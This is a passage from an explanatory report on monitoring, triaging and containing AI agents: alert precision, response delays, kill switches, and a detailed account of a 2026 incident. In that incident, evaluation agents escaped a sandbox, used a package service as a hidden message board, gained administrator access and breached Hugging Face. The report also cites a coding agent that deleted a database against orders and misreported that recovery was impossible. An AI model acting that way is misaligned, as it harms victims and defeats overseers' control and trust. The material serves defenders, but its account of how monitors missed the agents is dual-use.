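The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence before raising an alert. The system that Zhang, Yang and Xu tested flags a run that receives either a "malicious" label or three "suspicious" ones. If it flagged runs only for a "malicious" label, its detection rate would fall from 72.8% to 63.0% and its false-alarm rate from 5.9% to 4.4%. In the test, this meant missing eight more harmful runs to avoid one false alarm, which looks like a very bad tradeoff.

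The stricter rule looks better when harm is rare. With 10 harmful runs in 100,000, it would miss about one more harmful run a month and avoid about 1,500 false alarms, or 250 hours of work. The shop's single analyst would find slightly more harm, 1.3 runs a month instead of 1.1, because she would get through a larger share of the alerts. However, the estimated saving depends on one run in the test, since false alarms fell from four to three. On the validation set, counting "suspicious" labels added five false alarms and only two correct detections, so a team has to measure this trade-off on its own runs.

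A team can also write an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising alerts about one known harmless activity. Each exclusion is sensible on its own, but they tend to accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given attack technique.

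At the shop, an exclusion for uploads to the email provider could stay in place for years after the contract ends. Giving each exclusion an owner and an expiry date would prevent this. Dhananjeyan and U could see only the public rules, so they do not know how carefully companies maintain their own copies.

### Combining weak signals

An alert that means little alone may matter when several others occur around it. Risk-based alerting scores alerts based on such combinations, and analysts review the highest-scoring ones first. Companies that use it have reported large improvements, including an 80% cut in the number of alerts, but these reports are anecdotal.

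Uetz and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. They scored each alert on five properties: the severity of the rule, the number of alerts from the same machine around that time, the number of different rules involved, how rare the alert is, and whether it recurs at regular intervals. The combined score reached an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In the hardest dataset, with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, an analyst who read only the top 10% of alerts would have found 43 of the true ones using the combined score and about 29 using severity alone.

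At 10 minutes an alert, that reduces the work from about 1,530 hours to 153 and misses one true alert. But these results rely on scores that use alerts from after the event as well as before it. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, as a live system must if it ranks alerts immediately, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, little better than severity. A team can recover some of the benefit by waiting for later alerts, but this delays the ranking.

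Harm that produces only one alert is also likely to rank low. If the operations agent switches off the fraud check and does nothing else unusual, no other alerts will raise that alert's score. Yang and colleagues suggest that rare alert patterns could help to isolate real attacks, but they could examine only three attacks in that analysis. In the larger comparison by Uetz and colleagues, rarity alone did no better than chance on average.

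### Ranking by possible damage

Analysts can also prioritize alerts by the harm they could involve. A simple measure is expected loss, which is the probability that an alert is real multiplied by the damage if it is. Suppose one alert has a 0.1% chance of being a theft of the customer list, which would cost the shop $1 million, and another has a 2% chance of being a $5,000 mistake on a test server. The expected losses are $1,000 and $100, so analysts would investigate the possible theft first, even though it is less likely to be real.

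There is less evidence for weighting alerts by the importance of the machine or user than for combining signals. Uetz and colleagues left these weights out of their test because they are largely subjective and could bias the results when the attacks are already known. Weighting also misses harm in whatever the organisation has labelled unimportant. A compromised test server may do little damage but hold a password for something valuable, so a low damage estimate can be badly wrong.

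### Automated triage and the value of a second check

Triage is the first sorting of alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which junior analysts triage alerts and pass the serious cases to more experienced colleagues. A language model can take over some of this work by dismissing alerts that look harmless. A run then reaches a person only if the monitor flags it and the triage model does not dismiss it.

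How much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the triage model, like the monitor, would flag 5.9% of all harmless runs, and that it keeps 90% of the real alerts it receives. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, it also keeps only 5.9% of the monitor's false alarms. If they overlap, it keeps more of them:

| Share of false alarms the triage model keeps | Harmful runs reported | False alarms left | Precision | Analyst hours |
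|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (independent errors) | 6.6 | 348 | 1.8% | 59 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 2,950 | 0.22% | 493 |
| 100% (the same errors) | 6.6 | 5,899 | 0.11% | 984 |

In the last row, the triage model saves no work and still dismisses a tenth of the real alerts. A third check with fully independent errors and the same accuracy would raise the precision in the top row to about 22%. But models' mistakes tend to overlap, and they may all misclassify a harmless bulk export to an unfamiliar address as theft.

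A check that uses different information is more likely to make different mistakes. The shop could automatically ask the engineer who opened the ticket, "Did you expect the agent to send customer records to this address?" The engineer knows about the new email provider, which isn't in the trace that a second model would read. The check takes some of her time, and it fails if she answers yes without looking.

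### Watching only high-stakes actions

The remedies so far leave the base rate unchanged, but an organisation can raise it by monitoring only the runs that could do serious damage. Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly runs delete servers, change payment settings or export customer data, and 8 of the 10 harmful runs are among them. The base rate within this group is 1 in 250, forty times the rate across all runs. With the same monitor, the shop would get about 6 real alerts and 118 false ones, a precision of nearly 5%. Checking them all would take about 21 hours.

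The monitor now catches about 6 of the 10 harmful runs instead of 7, because it never examines 2 of them. But the shop's analyst can read every alert, and so finds about 6 harmful runs instead of 1. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, because a legitimate deletion looks more suspicious than a legitimate search. Even if the rate were 20%, the analyst would need only about 67 hours to read the alerts.

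These figures depend on the guess that most harm comes from actions the shop has already recognised as dangerous. That seems reasonable for theft and deletion, but less so for harm from a combination of ordinary steps, as when one run saved the file of customers' addresses in a shared folder and another made the file public. Spot checks are unlikely to reveal a wrong guess. If 2 harmful runs are among the 98,000 that the shop no longer monitors, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of including either.

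## How an alert leads to containment, and how long that takes

An alert prevents harm only if someone or something stops the agent before the damage is complete. Security teams call this containment, which means stopping the activity and cutting off its access. The time from the first harmful action to containment has five parts:

T = log delivery + detection + triage + decision + containment

Log delivery is the time a record takes to reach the SIEM, and detection is the time a rule or model then takes to raise an alert. Triage includes the alert's wait in the queue and the analyst's work on it. The decision to stop the agent may require a manager's approval, and the last part is the time needed to carry out that decision. Monitoring can prevent a harm only if T, the total of these times, is shorter than the time the harm takes.

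Suppose an attacker hijacks the shop's operations agent, which then acts every two seconds. The logs arrive after five minutes, triage takes 30 minutes, and the other three parts take no time. The agent completes 1,050 actions in the 35 minutes before anyone stops it. If the shop limits it to one consequential action a minute, such as a deletion, an upload or a settings change, it can complete only 35 of those.

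The limit also slows legitimate work. A task with 20 server changes would take about 20 minutes instead of less than one. The shop would also need a second limit, on records read per minute, because a single call can read 40,000 customer records.

Faster triage would help this shop more than faster logs. Halving the log delay would prevent 75 actions, while halving the triage time would prevent 450. But triage slows down sharply when false alarms fill the queue. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and an analyst can handle μ an hour, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average of

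1 / (μ − λ) hours

from an alert's arrival to the end of its triage. An analyst who needs 10 minutes per alert can handle six an hour. With three alerts an hour, the average is 20 minutes. With five it is an hour, and with 5.5 it is two hours. Reading the most severe alerts first shortens their wait but lengthens everyone else's.

Nights and weekends can add far more delay. If an alert arrives at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9:00 on Monday, the agent can keep acting for 63 hours, which is enough for 113,400 actions at one every two seconds. Many security teams report taking four hours or more to investigate and repair an anomaly, and at the same rate an agent could take 7,200 actions in four hours.

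### How much time different harms allow

The same response time can be ample for one harm and useless for another. The table compares three harms at the shop, assuming that an alert follows as soon as the logs arrive:

| Harm | Time the harm takes | Analyst stops the agent after 35 minutes | Software stops it after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live server | 2 seconds | Too late | Too late |
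| Reading 40,000 customer records, then uploading them | 6 minutes 15 seconds | Too late | In time |
| Copying 40,000 records at 25 an hour | 67 days | In time | In time |

In the middle row, software can stop the agent with 75 seconds to spare, but only if it acts on the bulk read alone, and bulk reads are often harmless. The shop's correlation rule does not trigger until the upload, which is too late.

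The slow theft in the last row would look normal at first, and a daily baseline might take 24 hours to reveal it. By then the agent would have copied 600 records, or 1.5% of the total, so a slow detector is good enough when the harm builds up slowly.

Some serious incidents also leave enough time for even a slow human response. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI tested its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the July 2026 incident. The system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI upgraded the system after that incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. In June, OpenAI's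 on-call staff investigated an alert about a related evaluation run and advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

### Harm that takes a single call

If the operations agent deletes a live server with one call, the damage occurs before the first log record appears, so no alert can prevent it, however quickly the team responds. The outcome then depends on whether someone can undo the deletion.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software, had deleted his project's live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, could not bring the data back. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, because a saved state had survived the deletion. The case shows that responders should check the backups themselves,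 because an agent's account of the damage may be wrong.

An organisation can set up its systems in advance so that many deletions are reversible. For example, the shop's cloud storage could hide deleted data but keep it for seven days before erasing it. The checkout would still stop working immediately, so an alert could not prevent the outage, but staff would have seven days instead of two seconds to prevent permanent loss. This works only if the agent's credentials do not allow it to erase the hidden data or shorten the seven-day period.

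Backups need the same protection, and they don't include changes made after the last copy. If the shop makes a backup at 02:00 and the agent deletes the database at 14:00, the shop loses 12 hours of orders unless it keeps a separate record of changes. The shop should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Theft is harder to reverse because nobody can recall a copy that has left the organisation. The organisation can sometimes make the copy useless. Hugging Face, for example, had already replaced two of its stolen credentials when OpenAI reported finding them. But the shop can't replace a customer's name and home address, which stay useful to a thief. For actions that are both fast and irreversible, the shop needs a safeguard that works beforehand, such as requiring an engineer's approval.

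### Containing an agent step by step

Suppose the shop's analyst concludes that an attacker has hijacked run B. She first pauses the run, which prevents the model from choosing further actions but keeps its working state for the investigation. The software around the model should pause it between tool calls where possible, because an interruption halfway through a database change can cause damage. Pausing the model does not stop programs that the agent has already started, so a script that is uploading files will continue until somebody ends it.

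She then revokes the agent's tokens, the temporary credentials it presents to other systems. Some services check each token against a central list, so they refuse a revoked one immediately. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so a token issued for an hour may keep working until the hour is up. If the agent could have copied the key that signs the tokens, the shop has to replace that key too, because anyone who holds it can make new tokens.

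Revoking access is much easier when each copy of the agent has its own identity. If every copy shares a key with several old scripts, revoking that key stops the scripts too, perhaps including the one that sends orders to the warehouse. Staff may hesitate for that reason, which adds to T.

The analyst next has to end the run's sub-agents and scheduled jobs. The parent run ID helps her find the sub-agents, but a job that the agent scheduled for the following night may appear only in the cloud provider's settings. She also has to remove the customer complaint that contained the hidden instructions. If she leaves it in the ticket, the next run that opens it may do the same thing.

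Blocking the machine's network access cuts off programs that the earlier steps missed. The block should be on equipment outside the machine, since an agent with broad privileges may be able to change the machine's own settings. If data is leaving the machine, the analyst should block access first. The block may also stop the sensor on the machine from reporting, so the team should leave a connection open for the sensor's records.

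The team copies the trace, the disk and, if possible, the machine's memory as evidence before it deletes or rebuilds anything. This is urgent for a short-lived agent because the system may erase the agent's container as soon as the run ends. When OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline in early July 2026, it kept the service's storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

Finally, the team undoes the agent's changes. At the shop this might mean restoring a deleted file, switching the fraud check back on and removing any accounts or keys the agent created. The trace provides a first list of changes, and the host sensor and cloud audit log help complete it. If the team cannot be sure it has found every change, it should rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

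Containing an agent may take more than stopping one process. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by its models. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running, denied outbound network access to the research workloads involved, and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

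By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every workload using that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Material left over from earlier runs had also let agents in a separate run regain administrator access. An organisation therefore needs an up-to-date list of its agents, models and credentials before an incident, because compiling one during the response takes time.

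### Stopping by a person or by software

Software can stop an agent within seconds, at any hour. A person is slower but can prevent a pointless interruption by first calling the engineer who opened the ticket.

Whether software should stop runs without asking depends largely on how often it would be wrong. Suppose that a wrongful pause costs the shop $200 in lost work, while a correct one prevents $50,000 of damage. If p is the probability that an alert is real, an automatic pause is worthwhile when

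p × 50,000 > (1 − p) × 200

which is true when p is above about 0.4%. With 10 harmful runs in 100,000, the shop's monitor has a precision of only 0.12%. Pausing a run at every alert would cost about $1.2 million a month in wrongful pauses and prevent roughly $350,000 of damage. If the shop monitored only its 2,000 high-stakes runs, where precision is nearly 5%, the wrongful pauses would cost about $24,000 and the correct ones would prevent roughly $300,000 of damage.

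These sums assume that every correct pause comes in time to prevent all the damage and that every wrongful pause costs $200, although interrupting the agent while it repairs the checkout during a sale could cost far more. The shop might therefore let software take steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a run or holding an upload, and leave more disruptive ones to people, such as revoking an account that other programs share.

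If people decide whether to contain an agent, the organisation has to settle in advance who can make that decision. An on-call analyst who needs permission from the agent's owner may lose half an hour trying to reach them, and the owner may be reluctant to interrupt their own project. It is safer to let the analyst pause any agent and discuss it afterwards. Restarting the agent should be a separate decision, because someone has to confirm that the cause is gone. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration.

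The organisation also needs a rule for alerts that nobody answers. The shop could page its analyst when an alert arrives, page a colleague five minutes later, and have software pause the run five minutes after that. With a five-minute log delay, a hijacked agent would run for 15 minutes on a Friday evening and complete 450 actions, compared with 113,400 if the alert waited until Monday.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

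OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its own research after the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, sets a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

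This makes a pause the default when the evidence is unclear. The more common practice is to stop a run only after confirming harm, which lets the agent continue after an unclear alert. But the pause is still only an expectation, and people have to carry it out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

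In August the monitoring was mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. An organisation with ordinary business agents might not accept that cost for every run, which is another reason to concentrate monitoring on high-stakes actions.

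The first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be some time after it happened. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, for the most advanced training runs and internal coding agents, a reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. In October OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With that change, a harmful action might wait up to 30 minutes for a check, 30 for the notification and 30 for the decision. At one action every two seconds, an agent could take 2,700 actions in those 90 minutes.

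OpenAI can be much faster than these limits. When a research model found a way to reach the live internet from a restricted training environment in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to The Tribune. Containment took much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run failed to stop automatically and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

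OpenAI said the failure of the automatic shutdown caused confusion over whether the run should have stopped. A responder who expects software to stop a run may wait for it to act, or may assume that nothing serious has happened because the run is continuing. An alert should therefore show whether the agent is still active, and the responder should have a manual stop that does not depend on the automatic one.

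In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a more dependable way to stop its research models. This central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job receives an ID from Control Room and attaches it to every request for model output. Before answering a request, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses and the model produces nothing further for that job. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers that helps the system handle so many requests.

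OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write and frequently change the code for their own jobs, so a stop mechanism in that code could easily break. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, which engineers call "failing closed". This keeps a stopped job from resuming during an outage, but it also halts every harmless job that uses the system. A research laboratory can probably tolerate that more easily than a shop whose agent is repairing the checkout.

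The 35 seconds cover only the last part of T. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a person or a monitoring system must first decide to intervene. If staff had given a stop instruction as soon as they began to review the September alert, Control Room could have cut the further activity from hours to seconds, but it would not have settled their doubts about whether to give the instruction. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures for how many false alerts have led to stops, so outsiders cannot judge how often the system interrupts harmless work.

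Control Room also leaves a job's code running after the stop, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), so a script the agent launched earlier could go on deleting files. A company that rents its model from a provider can't change the inference engine, but it could put a similar check in the gateway through which its agents call their tools. The gateway would then refuse any new actions.

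## What monitoring caught and missed in the agent incidents of 2026

In the best-documented agent incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed chronologies, and outside researchers have studied the agents' traces. OpenAI stopped the runs more than two months after the agents first sent each other unauthorised messages, and its staff saw several warning signs in that time.

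The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents could fetch software from an internal package service but were not supposed to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked outside the sandbox for answers or for ways to manipulate the scoring.

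This was overstepping, because no outside attacker directed the agents. Unlike the online shop's operations agent, they started with few permissions and gained more as they went.

### Warnings that staff saw

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Over the following days other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. They did not have to break into anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all a shared credential for the service.

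By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet from runs where OpenAI did not allow it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the internet access and the message board, but nobody escalated this far enough. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and what it meant. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why the observation went no further. It is now writing escalation rules that name specific behaviours, including unauthorised communication between runs, so that escalation depends less on one team's judgement.

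On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. The next day a security tool flagged a port sweep (a systematic search for services that accept connections) inside the research network. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

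The tool had worked, and the responders had most of the important facts, but they judged the activity tolerable. The setting probably encouraged this, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce scans and attempted break-ins. The alert therefore had an obvious innocent explanation, as many ordinary alerts do. For alerts of this kind, responders need to check whether the activity stayed within the test, for example whether the agent scanned only its assigned target or also the surrounding network.

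An outage exposed the agents' administrator access. The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. When responders investigated an alert the next day, they found an account, scripts and settings changes that the agents had made. By then, nearly nine days had passed since the agents gained access, and a less disruptive group might have kept it for longer. A simple rule that flagged new administrator accounts could have caught the agents much sooner, because they created two within 22 minutes of gaining access, and few ordinary research jobs have any reason to do that.

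### A repair that left another route open

OpenAI rebuilt the package service, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the paths the agents had used. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached a public website by a different route.

The repair, which involved rebuilding a server, fixed a flaw in one piece of software but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. After such a repair, a team should expect the agents to try again and should set an alert for the outcome it fears, in this case any contact with an outside address. Such an alert could have reached staff three days before the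 breach at Hugging Face.

The leaders also lacked facts that their colleagues had already found. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the 27 June responders had found it again. Besides a SIEM to link events, OpenAI needed someone to link the findings of separate investigations. Even a shared list of unusual agent behaviour would have helped if staff had been required to check it before restarting an evaluation.

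The shared credential made all of this harder to manage. It gave every agent a place to write, and on 26 June agents used it as a starting point to gain administrator access. Because the key was shared, it also hid which agent had left a message and could not be revoked for one job alone.

### Two weeks without an alert

OpenAI's published chronology lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, when the agents were most active. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a new message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

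There were no alerts mainly because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these research runs. OpenAI already had a model that reviewed more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, but that work had focused on coding, and the figure did not include the research runs.

Even if the existing system had covered ExploitGym, it might not have caught the attack in time, because it reviewed conversations only after they ended and many ExploitGym runs lasted for days. It might not have reviewed an agent that joined the attack on 11 July until after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

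A monitor reading the runs in real time would have had plenty of evidence. The agents discussed the message board openly in their reasoning, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

By 20 July, the part of the package service that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and directories, all created since the rebuild two weeks earlier. After a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimated that fewer than 5% of the entries that were not messages came from ordinary use. Comparing the number of new entries per hour with a baseline might have revealed the problem without anyone reading a message. But agents had been misusing the earlier service since at least May, so a baseline fitted to that period would have treated some of the misuse as normal.

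OpenAI's network controls also produced a signal. On 9 July they blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another way out. A single blocked attempt is usually weak evidence of a problem, since ordinary software often tries to contact outside addresses, but this one was more suspicious because the agent had just gained control of the machine that runs its sandbox.

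The traces gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those times and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. A correlation rule that looks for two events within ten minutes of each other cannot use such a trace. About 7% of the traces also contained partly unreliable records.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

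The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Within 26 minutes they had posted some of the company's credentials to their message board. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one of its production machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model triages security alerts to separate real signals from daily noise. Only the combination of alerts revealed the compromise.

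Hugging Face published a less flattering account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity as they should have or connected the signals while the attack was running.

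Both accounts can be true if the correlation succeeded late. That would fit Uetz and colleagues' finding that combining alerts works much better once the later alerts have arrived.

According to noze, the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore recognised the intrusion at most 57.6 hours after the first theft of data. An effective response in the first 11 hours would have come before the agents ran any commands on the company's machines, but even a response after half an hour would have been too late to prevent the first theft of credentials.

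The weekend may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests it did not always do so before. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on weekends, but its staff acted the same day on at least the last two, so weekend staffing does not explain everything that went wrong there.

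Hugging Face's lockout ended the attack, which had already slowed. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the work. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. The remaining agents still did damage. By noze's figures, about 5,000 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 12 and 13 July, and OpenAI's chronology dates the download of Hugging Face's source code to early on the 13th. A lockout on the evening of the 12th would have prevented that download.

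Fortune (2026) reported, from Hugging Face's account, that most of the agents' actions failed. Failures can help defenders, because an agent that makes hundreds of failed attempts leaves far more traces than one that already knows what will work, but they also give analysts more evidence to sort. The loss of customer content was limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test's challenges and solutions.

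### Reading the evidence afterwards

Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The models reconstructed the order of events, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The rest were also in the logs, but the team had to decode the agents' traffic to find them.

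The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help because it was sending them real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one.

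Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying 1,300 traces. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, or roughly $300 per trace. Most traces were too long for a person to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

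The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers doubt they would have noticed if their tools had misled them on purpose. Language models can greatly speed up an investigation, but someone still has to check the most important events against the original records.

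### How the two companies made the connection

For several days each company had part of the explanation. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, an irony Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name the owner of the autonomous agent it reported was responsible.

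OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests connected with the package service. The alert concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the alerts in OpenAI's chronology was about that attack. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

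The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These details showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

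OpenAI would probably have discovered the breach even if Hugging Face had missed it, because its own investigation found the stolen credentials, but only a week after the attack ended. If the companies had compared server and account names earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own server before the agents read its stored secrets on the 19th.

### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught the attack?

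OpenAI says its current monitor, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been ample time to stop the runs. The company does not specify which activity it counts as initial. Agents reached a public website about 76 hours before they first took data from Hugging Face, so an alert at that point would have given about three days' notice.

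The claim is plausible, partly because there were so many agents to catch. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted to it. Suppose a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each one. If those chances were independent, it would have flagged at least one agent with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵³ ≈ 99.6%

In practice, the chances of catching each agent would not be independent, because most of the agents ran on the same model and read the same messages. A monitor that misunderstood one might misunderstand them all. Even so, it is much easier to catch at least one of 53 agents that write openly about what they are doing than to catch a single agent that deletes the wrong server.

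False alarms would also have been less of a problem than in the shop's case. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the evaluation. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that joined the message board made up 6% of them. A monitor as accurate as the one Zhang, Yang and Xu tested would have flagged about 870 of those agents and 1,110 others. That is a precision of 44%, so responders would have found a real case within the first few alerts they opened.

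When a model in training reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer it offers to Codex users would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

However, the claim about the new monitor comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues did not check it because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its searches for this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do less well on unfamiliar misbehaviour. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the test. That rate is hard to keep low in a hacking evaluation, where even an agent that follows the rules spends its time planning attacks.

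Paging the security team might not have stopped the agents either. On 27 June staff received a genuine alert, found the message board and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, which make a pause the default, they would probably have had to stop it. The new default probably matters more than the claimed day's notice, because the records from May and June show that people had the evidence and did not act on it.

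### How long detection took

The table compares the stages of this incident with the September training run. The times start at the first known harmful action and end when someone noticed it or, in the September case, when the system raised an alert.

| What happened | When it began | Who noticed | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents left each other messages | 12 May | An OpenAI team | Staff observation | About 2 weeks |
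| Agents gained administrator access to the package service | 26 June | OpenAI's responders | Alert after an outage | 9 days |
| Agents reached the internet after the repair | 8 July | OpenAI's responders | Investigation of a later alert | About 12 days |
| Agents breached Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Combination of alerts | Under 58 hours |
| The same breach | 11 July | OpenAI's responders | Stolen credentials in stored files | About 9 days |
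| A model in training reached the internet | September | OpenAI's monitoring system | Automated alert | Within 15 minutes |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach about a week before OpenAI, which ran the agents. Hugging Face was looking for intruders in its production systems, whereas OpenAI expected its agents to behave like attackers inside a test. The September alert came far faster than any detection in the spring or summer, but by then OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and knew what to look for.

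Five of the six rows come from one chain of events at OpenAI, so they don't establish a typical detection time for AI agents. Wijk and colleagues note reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, but few organisations publish this much detail about their failures.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because an organisation that stops an agent within minutes seldom has a reason to announce it. Suppose organisations catch 80 of 100 incidents within an hour and the other 20 after more than a day. If they publish 5% of the quick cases and half of the slow ones, readers will see 4 quick cases and 10 slow ones, so slow detection will appear to account for 71% of incidents when the true share is 20%.

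Incidents that nobody notices bias the record in the opposite direction because they never appear in it. Hugging Face's customers learned of the July attack because the alerts it triggered were eventually combined. A smaller theft by a single agent, with a few dozen actions instead of 17,600, might have left too few signals to combine.

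## What access controls do that monitoring cannot

Access controls block an action before it happens, whereas a monitoring alert usually appears after the system has carried it out. A theft that leaves only a few signals may escape every detector, but an agent without permission to read the customer table can't steal its records, even if nobody ever looks at the log. If the operations agent can delete a live server in two seconds, only blocking the request will prevent the deletion.

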